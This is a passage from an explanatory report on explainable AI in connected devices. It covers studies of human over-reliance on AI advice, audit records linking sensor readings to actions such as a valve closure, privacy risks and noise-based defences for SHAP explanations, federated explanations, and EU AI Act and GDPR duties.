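Some researchers expect explanations to expose errors, because a bad reason suggests that the answer may be wrong. Visser and colleagues cite the paper that introduced LIME, which gives an example of an explanation revealing that a model had based its decision on a false causal link. Some studies in Jackson and colleagues' review support this expectation, finding that clinicians trusted the AI less when its incorrect advice came with explanations.

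*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle et al., 2025) also found that explanations helped. In the study, 213 people tried to make a soft-boiled egg by adjusting the settings of a simulated egg-cooking machine. A bar chart, a list of rules and a written explanation all increased success and reduced the number of attempts. This task is closer to running industrial equipment than judging car prices is. But the explanations showed people which settings to change, and people saw immediately whether each change had worked, while an operator deciding whether a compressor will fail next week gets no such feedback.

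The opposing view is that explanations mostly persuade people to accept the AI's answer. The car-price experiment and three studies in Jackson and colleagues' review support this view. In those three studies, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Physicians distrusted 52.9% of the correct outputs from an ordinary reasoning model, but only 4.6% of those from a version that visibly used tools to reach its answer. The share of wrong outputs they trusted barely fell, from 27.4% to 23.9%. The two systems gave different answers, so the visible tool use may not fully explain these changes.

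Persuasion explains more of these results, at least for single judgements that people can't easily verify. If a system is usually right, persuading people to accept its advice produces more correct decisions, but persuasive explanations would do damage if the system became less accurate.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a way to reconcile the two views, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the AI's recommendation, and that most explanations don't. For example, a cold-room operator who is told "The door has been open for 40 minutes" can go and look at the door, but "Temperature added 0.50 to the score" gives them nothing to check.

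People also seem to decide, partly on purpose, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. In the experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers when the task was hard to do alone. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

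The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If an operator can accept an alert with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, a better explanation may not do much to help them reject false alerts.

Even when an explanation is easy to check, people may still rely on a wrong prediction. The clinicians who saw the biased model's heatmaps could look at the highlighted bones on the X-ray, but most of the harm remained. To use that clue, they had to realise that bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis and then discount the prediction. The factory workers in Zug had an easier job because the heatmap highlighted the defect itself.

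### Expertise and experience with AI

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from bad recommendations. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

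An explanation may also reduce an expert's advantage. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online answered questions about tutoring, sometimes with wrong AI suggestions. When they saw only the AI's answer, the tutors over-relied on it 66.0% of the time and the others 75.5%. When they also saw written reasoning, the two groups' rates of over-reliance did not differ significantly.

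Familiarity with AI can matter as much as knowledge of the subject. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that when a wrong AI suggestion came with a written explanation, people without experience of AI abandoned their first choice for it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. The experienced group switched to wrong suggestions most often with bar charts, at 59.0%. A company that tests its dashboard on its own engineers could therefore choose a format that misleads the dashboard's users.

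### Showing uncertainty and withholding predictions

A system could display how likely it is to be wrong. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of this in medicine. In one, displaying the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but their performance fell when the AI appeared highly certain. In the other, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not non-experts. Raees and Papangelis report that displaying uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance in the experiments they reviewed. A displayed probability can help only if it is accurate, and models that detect network attacks can assign high probabilities to their wrong answers even when they miss an attack.

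Another option is to hide doubtful predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for up to three conditions per patient. For some conditions, the display withheld the prediction and told the clinician that the model deferred to them. The table covers the conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few where it was correct but the researchers withheld it to imitate an imperfect filter.

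| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about their original level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although each of them had confirmed beforehand that it was not. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

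The filter in this experiment used the known diagnoses to find the wrong predictions. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would probably do less well. The same misunderstanding could arise on a dashboard that shows a warning for room 11 and a blank for room 12. A message such as "No prediction: check this room yourself" would be safer than a blank, but Jabbour and colleagues' message was nearly as explicit and did not prevent the problem.

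Raees and Papangelis report better results for cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking them to give their own answer first. This takes time and effort, so an operator couldn't do it for every alert, but it may be worth the delay before an action that is hard to reverse, such as shutting down a production line.

### Operators who face many alerts

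Most of this evidence comes from people who made a few careful judgements in an artificial setting. Participants in the car-price experiment assessed 16 cars and had to spend at least 20 seconds on each. Only 2 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinics, and 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. The percentages from these studies therefore do not apply unchanged to connected systems, but researchers studying those systems must still count right and wrong outputs separately.

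The damage from over-reliance depends most on how often the system is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 readings (0.6%). Over-reliance does little damage overall when there are so few errors to accept. Alerts from connected devices can be far less reliable. For the truck-maintenance model, 96% of the most urgent warnings were false alarms.

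In the car-price study, separate verdicts raised the acceptance of right advice by 4.9 percentage points and of wrong advice by 6.1. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, that means about two more correct decisions per hundred. If people responded the same way to a less accurate system, the benefit would disappear at about 55% accuracy, and the display would do harm below that level, where many alert systems fall.

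A heavy workload could lead operators to rely on AI too much or too little. *MDEF-AI* links time pressure and mental overload to greater reliance on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that wrong AI advice led to new errors in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent but seemed to make them more severe, though there may have been too few errors to be sure. Security teams also have the opposite problem of ignoring most of their alerts. An explanation that makes analysts more willing to act might therefore help, even if it doesn't help them recognise false alarms.

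Busy people may also read explanations selectively. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician who treats HIV patients described opening an explanation only when the AI's risk rating differed from their own. Doing this saves time and can keep someone from rejecting a good recommendation. But someone who wrongly agrees with the AI will never open the explanation that might have changed their mind. For actions that could do serious harm, the main evidence should therefore appear beside the alert without a click.

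Unlike most participants in these experiments, operators use the same system for months and often learn whether an alert was right, because an engineer inspects the compressor or a blocked camera turns out to be harmless. This feedback could teach them when to trust the system, but it could also make them give up on it too soon. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes clinicians whose trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the AI was performing as well as expected.

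A company could measure the effect of explanations on its own operators by replaying past alerts with known outcomes, showing explanations for a random half, and filling in the same table as for the 100 alerts above. If explanations reduced the share of wrong alerts that operators reject from 50% to 40%, the company would need about 390 wrong alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one alert in five is wrong, that means nearly 2,000 alerts per group, and more if only a few operators take part, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

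## What must be recorded so that a decision can be audited, and who may see it?

A company can replay past alerts, or investigate an accident, only if it has kept the readings, the model version and the outcome. These records can also reveal people's lives in detail. For example, a burglar who saw the log an engineer uses to find out why a home's heating came on might be able to work out when the house is empty.

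### From a closed valve back to the sensors

Georgiades sketches an investigation in which a system closes a valve and an incident follows. To make this concrete, suppose the valve supplies cooling water to a cold room's compressor. A model estimates the probability of a leak from three sensors, and a rule closes the valve when the probability reaches 0.80. One evening the valve closes, the compressor overheats, and staff find no leak. An engineer starts with the outcome and works backwards:

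| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Water flow fell to zero at 17:42:21 |
| Valve | Received a command and closed at 17:42:19 |
| Command | "Close valve 4", sent at 17:42:18 |
| Decision | Leak rule, version 7: close at 0.80 or more |
| Model output | Leak probability of 0.91 from model version 12, with SHAP scores |
| Transformed input | Latest flow and moisture, and a ten-second average of pressure |
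| Sensor readings | Flow, pressure and floor moisture, each with its time and calibration |

Each record has to identify the records it came from. Timestamps alone might not show which ones those were if two rules could both close the valve, or if the model produced several outputs in the same second.

Suppose the SHAP scores attribute the model's output mostly to low pressure. The engineer tests the pressure sensor and finds that it has been reading low since Monday. The engineer can then follow the same links forwards, from each faulty reading to every model output, decision and action that used it. The search might reveal two earlier valve closures and a pump that slowed down on Tuesday night, which nobody had connected with the sensor.

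This kind of forward search finds only actions. If a moisture sensor had been stuck on "dry" during a real leak, the valve might have stayed open, and the search would find no closure. To catch such cases, the system must also record decisions to do nothing. A model that runs every minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, so a developer might keep a full trace for each action and only the input, output and versions for the rest.

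### The minimum record

Georgiades proposes eight fields for every record and gives an example for a temperature sensor:

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which device or component produced the record | Temperature sensor 3 at site 7 |
| Time | When the event happened | 8 August 2026, 17:42:15.238 |
| Trace identifier | Which chain of events it belongs to | A code shared by the whole chain |
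| Parents | Which records it came from | None, because the chain starts here |
| Version | Which calibration, model or rule was active | Calibration 12 |
| Context | What is needed to interpret the value | Celsius, zone 4 |
| Quality | How reliable the value and time are | Confidence 0.97, clock accurate to 2 ms |
| Integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | A hash or signature |

A forward search relies mainly on the parents field. One pressure reading may feed both a leak alarm and a pump controller, which belong to different chains, so a single trace identifier can't connect the reading to both.

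A hash is a short code computed from a record's contents. If someone changes "0.91" to "0.71" after the accident, the record no longer matches its hash. But a person who can edit the record can usually recompute a hash stored beside it, so the operator should keep a copy of the hash somewhere that person can't reach. A digital signature also shows which device's secret key signed the record. Neither a hash nor a signature proves that the reading was right, because a device with a faulty sensor can sign a wrong pressure.

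Georgiades also proposes a rule called "no orphan actuation". A critical action must have a complete trace to the decision that authorised it and the evidence behind that decision, or the system must mark it as degraded. The rule needn't delay the action. A valve that can stop a flood should close even if the logging service is down, but the record should show that evidence is missing.

### Measuring whether a trace is complete

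Trace completeness is the number of links that an auditor can verify, divided by the number required:

*C* = verified links ÷ required links

The valve's trace has eight required links. Three connect the sensor readings to the transformed input, and five connect the remaining records in order. If the pressure record fails its integrity check and nobody recorded the outcome, the auditor can verify six of the eight links, so completeness is 0.75.

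The score gives every link equal weight. If only the link between the command and the decision were missing, completeness would be higher, at 7/8 (0.875), but the engineer could not trace back from the valve to the rule, the model or any sensor. An audit report should list the missing links as well as the score.

The orphan-actuation rate is the share of a system's critical actions that have incomplete traces. If 3 of 40 have incomplete traces, the rate is 7.5%. Georgiades recommends a target of zero for a mature system.

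This formula counts every incomplete trace, including those the system correctly marked as degraded. If it marked two of the three, the system broke the rule only once, but its rate is still 7.5%. An operator should report both the number of unmarked gaps and the overall rate. The first shows whether the system discloses missing evidence, and reporting the second prevents a developer from satisfying the rule by marking everything as degraded.

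Another measure, cross-layer coverage, counts how many parts of the path from sensor to actuator a trace includes. If an audit requires evidence of sensing, communication, preprocessing, the model, the decision and the actuator, a SHAP chart alone covers only the model, one of the six parts.

Georgiades's measure of stale evidence subtracts the time of the *newest* piece of evidence from the time of the action, so it can miss old readings. If the flow reading is one second old and the pressure reading is an hour old, the result is one second. For safety, the age of the oldest reading the model used would be more informative.

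### What existing tools supply

Developers can use existing standards for some of this. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has published two relevant ones, and the MQTT messaging protocol can carry some of the information.

| Tool | What it supplies | What the valve investigation also needs |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | A vocabulary for recording that one thing came from another through some activity | How messages travelled and whether the valve moved |
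| W3C Thing Descriptions | A machine-readable description of a device, its sensor channels and its possible actions | What the device actually did at 17:42 |
| MQTT message properties | Space for a trace identifier and other details alongside a reading | Agreed fields that survive translation into other protocols |

PROV could record that the gateway derived the average pressure from ten readings. A Thing Description could identify the sensor and its unit, and MQTT could carry the identifiers that connect them. The gateway is often the weak point, because it may keep only the pressure when it passes a message to a device that uses another protocol.

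Georgiades would require such a gateway to preserve the necessary fields or report which ones it has lost. The proposal does not specify whether developers should extend existing protocols or create a new one. It has no reported deployment, so nobody knows how often gateways from different suppliers would meet its requirements.

### The burden on small devices

The temperature in Georgiades's example fits in four bytes. The whole record, written as text with a full-length trace identifier and hash, would take about 300 bytes. A sensor that created one record a second would fill 512 kB of memory, the amount on a typical microcontroller, in less than half an hour. Sending the records would also drain the sensor's battery.

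Most of the fields rarely change, so the sensor doesn't need to send them every time. It could send the reading and a sequence number, and the gateway could add the sensor's identity, unit and calibration. Georgiades allows small devices to use summaries, references and off-device storage, provided that an auditor can still verify the trace. Researchers have yet to establish how much bandwidth, memory and energy this would save.

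Leaving the work to the gateway also means that its errors can enter the record. The faulty gateway in the storeroom, which changed °F to °C without converting the number, would have written 41 °F as "41 °C" in a correctly formatted record. The gateway should therefore keep the original message as well as its own version.

Georgiades compares the ideal system to an aircraft's flight recorder. Devices would keep compact records during normal operation and preserve those from the relevant period when something went wrong. This suits a slow fault less well than a sudden accident, because a pressure sensor's readings from Monday may be gone by the time an engineer discovers the problem on Friday.

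### Taking part is different from causing

The trace shows that the decision to close the valve used the faulty pressure reading. As with the storeroom fan, the engineer can rerun the decision with the correct value to see whether the fault changed the outcome. If the leak probability falls from 0.91 to 0.40, the valve would have stayed open. If it falls only to 0.86, the valve would have closed anyway, and the engineer needs to look at the other sensors.

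A cause can also be missing from the trace. A second moisture sensor might have shown that the floor was dry, but its battery had run out and the model ran without its reading. A search that starts from the valve will find the readings the model used, but it will find the missing one only if the system recorded that it was missing.

The trace also does not show that closing the valve damaged the compressor. The compressor may already have been overheating at 17:40, and its temperature record would help show whether it was.

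### How an explanation can show that nobody is home

Suppose a model forecasts a home's electricity use for the next hour from what each appliance has used recently. It makes the same forecast at 6 p.m. on Tuesday and Thursday, but the SHAP scores, in kilowatt-hours, are different:

| | Tuesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cooker | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Lights and television | +0.2 | −0.2 |
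| Water heater on a timer | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Forecast | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Someone who sees only the forecasts can't tell the evenings apart, but the scores suggest that a resident was cooking on Tuesday and out on Thursday. One such Thursday is weak evidence that the resident was out, since they may have been asleep, but the same pattern every Thursday would be useful to a burglar.

For a simple model, an outsider can recover the actual reading. If the model adds 0.5 kWh to the forecast for every kilowatt-hour that the cooker has just used, and the cooker's average is 0.6 kWh, its SHAP score is

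φ = 0.5 × (reading − 0.6)

A score of −0.3 means that the reading was zero. The cooker was off.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues warn in *HXAI* (2026) that detailed explanations of energy use could reveal occupancy and daily routines. Most direct evidence comes from other household data. In *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (2026), a neural network used a home's electricity readings to identify when a kettle was on, with an F1 score of 0.97. Masking the readings reduced the score to 0.25. *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding* (2024) lists other details that researchers believe electricity use can reveal, including habits, employment status and illness.

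Encryption does not necessarily hide these patterns. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025) describes how an observer could estimate when residents were out by watching their devices' encrypted wireless traffic for three weeks. The observer could not confirm where the residents went.

Although these studies didn't test SHAP scores, a list of scores by appliance saves an intruder the work of separating the kettle's electricity use from the rest of the home's, so an operator should protect it at least as carefully as the meter readings.

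### Other information that explanations leak

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Some attacks reconstruct a person's data from an explanation. In one, the attacker sends invented records to a service, learns how the inputs relate to the Shapley values it returns, and uses that relationship to reconstruct another customer's data from a stolen explanation. Researchers demonstrated this attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Another attack inferred race or sex from explanations even though the model used neither as an input, because other inputs were correlated with them.

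A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This could reveal a person's illness if, for example, everyone in the data had it. In a study of brain-wave recordings, the attack's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when the attacker also had counterfactual explanations. But results vary widely, and some attacks using counterfactuals did little better than guessing.

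Explanations can also help someone copy a model. In one experiment, an attacker built a copy that recognised handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, using 10 queries when the model returned gradients and 1,000 when it returned only labels. Someone with a copy of an intrusion detector could practise evading it in private.

Oksuz and colleagues point out that many studies add explanations and improve the attack method at the same time, so their figures can overstate how much the explanations themselves leak. The review also finds no type of explanation that is unsafe in every setting.

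Switching off explanations doesn't remove the risk completely, because an attacker can sometimes calculate similar ones from the model's predictions. Protecting the training data doesn't protect a new customer, because Thursday's explanation can reveal that the cooker was off even if the model never trained on data from that home.

### Access by role and limits on retention

Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data. Operators should encrypt them, give each person only the access their job requires, delete them after a set time, and log who opens them. Here is one way to divide access to records from home energy systems:

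| Role | Access |
|---|---|
| Resident | Exact explanations for their own home |
| Repair engineer | Readings, versions and links for the faulty device during the fault |
| Grid operator | Totals for many homes |
| Investigator | The full trace of one incident, with every access logged |

These controls are standard in other computer systems, but the review classes their use for explanations as a proposal that researchers haven't tested against these attacks. The controls also can't stop an authorised person from sharing what they see.

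Sengupta and colleagues propose a similar division between homes and electricity companies. A protected computer in each home calculates exact explanations and keeps them there. An outside organisation must have an agreement that limits which questions it can ask, how detailed the answers are, how much privacy the household can lose in total, and how long the agreement lasts. When the household reaches its privacy limit, the computer stops answering questions.

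The design treats the household as one party. People who live together may need protection from each other, since exact explanations could let a controlling partner see when someone left the house. A home system could reduce this risk by showing residents weekly totals by default instead of hourly scores.

Privacy and auditing conflict over how long to keep records. Deleting appliance records after a week limits what a thief can steal, but it prevents an auditor from tracing the decisions affected by a sensor that failed a month ago. The operator could keep complete traces of critical actions for longer and delete routine readings sooner, unless the law sets a minimum period.

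Replacing an old reading with its hash may not hide the reading. If a thermometer can report only 1,000 values, and the other fields are known, anyone with the hash can try all 1,000 and find the match. Adding a secret random number before computing the hash prevents this, provided the operator stores the number separately.

### Adding noise

An operator who wants to share explanations more widely can add random noise to them. Differential privacy is a mathematical way of deciding how much. It limits how much the probability of any published result can change when one piece of protected data changes. The limit is a factor of *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718 and ε is called the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise:

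average size of the noise = sensitivity ÷ ε

The sensitivity is the most that one piece of protected data can change the result. If the sensitivity is 1, the average size of the noise is 1 when ε is 1 and 0.1 when ε is 10.

Noise with an average size of 1 would hide the cooker's score of +0.7 in a single home, but it distorts a total across many homes proportionally much less. If 100 homes each have a cooker score of +0.7, the true total is 70. Positive and negative noise partly cancel, so the published total would typically be wrong by about 11. The grid operator could still see that cooking contributes heavily to the evening peak.

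Sengupta and colleagues use this approach for their neighbourhood totals, but their guarantee covers only a single time step. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the system takes a reading every 15 minutes. Changing one reading can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.65. A resident who goes out for four hours affects 16 readings, which raises the effective ε to 8 and the factor to nearly 3,000. A strong guarantee for the whole evening would require much more noise or less frequent answers.

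If someone requests the same explanation 100 times and receives fresh noise each time, averaging the answers removes about 90% of the noise. The limit on total privacy loss is meant to prevent this. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes reusing earlier explanations as another remedy.

Reusing a saved explanation also helps auditors. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that a method that adds random noise gives a different explanation each time for the same input. An auditor who reran the method might then suspect that somebody had altered the record, so the operator should save the version that the user saw.

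### What noise does to faithfulness

Noise can change which inputs appear important. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), adding noise to SHAP scores left eight of the top ten inputs in place, and the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.79. Adding noise inside the model, with the same privacy budget of 1.2, left seven in place and made the model much less useful. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) found that noise significantly reordered the most important inputs of tree-based models.

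Other results are more encouraging. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the explanations' faithfulness mostly stayed stable after researchers added privacy protection. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image models. Adding noise, capping extreme scores and hiding some of the scores cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

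These findings may be compatible. The fraud study compared noisy explanations with the originals, while a faithfulness test compares an explanation with the model it describes. If noise during training changes the model, a new explanation can be faithful to that model and still differ from the old one. Also, the *DeepLeak* defences targeted membership inference, so they may not hide whether a cooker was on.

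Karras and colleagues found that only a minority of studies of explanations in the IoT measured how much privacy protection reduces usefulness. Until better evidence exists, operators should keep exact scores for investigators, under strict access control, and add noise to summaries that many people can see. An investigator who has only noisy scores can't tell whether a surprising ranking came from the model or from the privacy protection.

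### When sites explain the same input differently

Federated learning, in which sites train a shared model without pooling their raw data, makes SHAP scores harder to compare across sites because each site has only its own past data for filling in unknown readings.

Suppose two food companies share a model whose alarm score rises by 0.05 for every degree. One company's cold room is usually at 4 °C, and the other's fruit-ripening room is usually at 14 °C. When both rooms are at 10 °C, the first site gives temperature a SHAP score of 0.05 × (10 − 4), or +0.30, and the second gives it 0.05 × (10 − 14), or −0.20. The first site therefore reports that temperature raised the score, while the second reports that it lowered it, even though the model and the reading are the same.

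In *Federated SHAP*, Ducange, Marcelloni and colleagues found such reversals when they divided public datasets among ten simulated sites. For one record, some sites gave an input a positive score and others a negative one. In their solution, the sites use a clustering method to agree on 50 typical records as a shared background sample, sending only summary statistics to a central server. Every site then calculates SHAP scores with this sample and gets the same answer.

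They also compared the scores with those from a background containing all the sites' training data, which real sites could not pool. In one test, the discrepancy was 2.23 with the 50 typical records and 4.31 with randomly invented ones. Another option was to pool real records after adding noise. This worked about as well as the typical records with an ε of 10, but was often worse than using invented data with an ε of 1.

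In *Leveraging Explainability of AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems in a Federated Environment*, Ducange, Fazzolari and colleagues (2025) applied the shared background to attack detection across private networks. They report consistent explanations and accuracy comparable to a centrally trained model's.

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment*, take a different approach. Each site trains a small model to imitate the main one and sends the server a short, noisy summary of which inputs matter. The server combines the summaries by taking medians, and each site adjusts its small model so that its explanations move closer to the result. Wasif and colleagues measured disagreement on a scale from 0 to about 0.69, using eight simulated sites:

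| Data and method | Sites with similar data | Sites with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, separate explanations | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| Handwritten digits, aligned explanations | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| Income records, separate explanations | 0.003 | 0.059 |
| Income records, aligned explanations | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The alignment step may account for only part of the lower disagreement. When the researchers switched it off in a separate test on the digits, disagreement rose only from 0.084 to 0.093. Each method also had its own reference point for measuring disagreement, so the comparison between methods is rough.

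Agreement between explanations may not always be desirable. The right SHAP background depends on the question, and the ripening room's operator may prefer a local one. Pushing explanations to agree could also hide a real difference, such as one site's sensors behaving unlike the rest. A site could show both a shared and a local explanation if it labelled them clearly. For an audit, it must also record which background each explanation used, because an investigator who reran SHAP with a different one could get the opposite sign from the same model and reading.

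## What do laws and standards require?

Keeping the records behind a closed valve can be a legal duty as well as good engineering, and so can explaining the closure to the people it affects. In the European Union (EU), these duties come from several laws that cover different devices and start on different dates. This is the position in early December 2026:

| Law | Main duty that matters here | Start date |
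|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Give people information about the logic of certain automated decisions | May 2018 |
| Data Act | Give users the data their connected products generate | 12 September 2025 |
| AI Act, transparency rules | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules | Report exploited weaknesses and severe security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
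| Product Liability Directive | Disclose evidence in compensation claims | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Keep logs, inform deployers, allow human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main rules | Build in security, including records of security events | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk products | The same as for high-risk uses | 2 August 2028 |

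The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A heart monitor launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without the logs that the Act will require from a competing monitor launched that September.

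The transparency rules that began to apply in August 2026 require much less. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, such as virtual assistants, must make clear that the systems are AI unless this is obvious. A thermostat with a voice assistant may have to identify itself as AI, but this rule doesn't require it to explain why the heating came on.

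### When is a connected device high-risk?

A connected device can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use.

For products, the AI must be either a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an independent assessment before sale. A safety component is a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them.

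Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software intended only to save energy by making a household gas heating appliance burn fuel more efficiently is still a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. Software that learns a household's routine and schedules the heating is not a safety component if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills.

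The Omnibus added a similar distinction to the Act. The amended articles in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exclude AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Independent assessments that a product needs only because of risks such as radio interference also do not count, which matters for connected devices because many contain a radio.

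The Omnibus also moved machinery, including many factory robots, out of the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes this category as narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classifies an AI pressure sensor in a water-monitoring system as high-risk. It does not classify a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline as high-risk, because separate safety systems would still work if the tool failed.

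Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then only "enriches" the operator's decision. A developer could reasonably describe the same software either way. The examples are still drafts. A developer in doubt should record what would happen if the AI failed, which is better evidence of risk than a description of its purpose.

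### Logs, instructions and human oversight

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells it under their own name, from the deployer, who uses it at work. Article 12 requires automatic logging throughout a high-risk system's life. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different rule.

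Article 12 requires a record of events, but it does not prescribe an attribution method or, for most systems, list the fields that a log must contain. A provider could meet the duty without computing SHAP scores, and a SHAP chart would not replace the record of events.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human-oversight measures, and explain how to collect and read its logs. They must also cover the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider can use SHAP to help meet Article 13, but a SHAP chart of how much temperature contributed to an alarm (0.50, for example) does not show how often the alarm is wrong or in what conditions it fails.

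Article 14 requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its limits, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret its output, override it and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. An explanation may help them interpret the output, but it cannot give them a way to stop the system. Explanations also do not reliably prevent over-reliance, as Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with a biased model showed.

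### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 86*, people affected by certain AI-based decisions have a right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

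A warehouse worker dismissed partly because of a wearable's score of their performance could use this right, since monitoring workers' performance is a listed high-risk use. The employer would have to explain how managers used the score and what else they considered. SHAP could show why the model gave a low score, but not whether a manager checked it or ignored a doctor's note. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

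The right has two large gaps for connected devices. It covers only high-risk uses on the list, so it doesn't cover a medical device that is high-risk solely because of product law. It also expressly excludes critical infrastructure, which is on the list. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* confirms that people cannot use the right for decisions based on safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

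As the amended Act is worded, the Article 86 right to an explanation probably has little practical effect before December 2027, so even the warehouse worker may have to wait. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which formally applied from 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk uses start only in December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly.

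Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may limit Article 86's practical impact.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to personal data whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 15 lets a person obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and information about their significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide such information without being asked.

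These duties mainly concern decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An automatic decision to cut off a household's electricity because of its meter readings would probably qualify. A cold-room alarm doesn't qualify, because it is about a compressor, and a thermostat that lowers the heating by a degree usually doesn't either.

Involving a human doesn't always remove the duties. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. By the same reasoning, an organisation might still have the duties if an employee approves every risk score from a wearable without considering it.

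The Court explained what people are entitled to know in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The customer asked the credit-scoring company how it had used her data.

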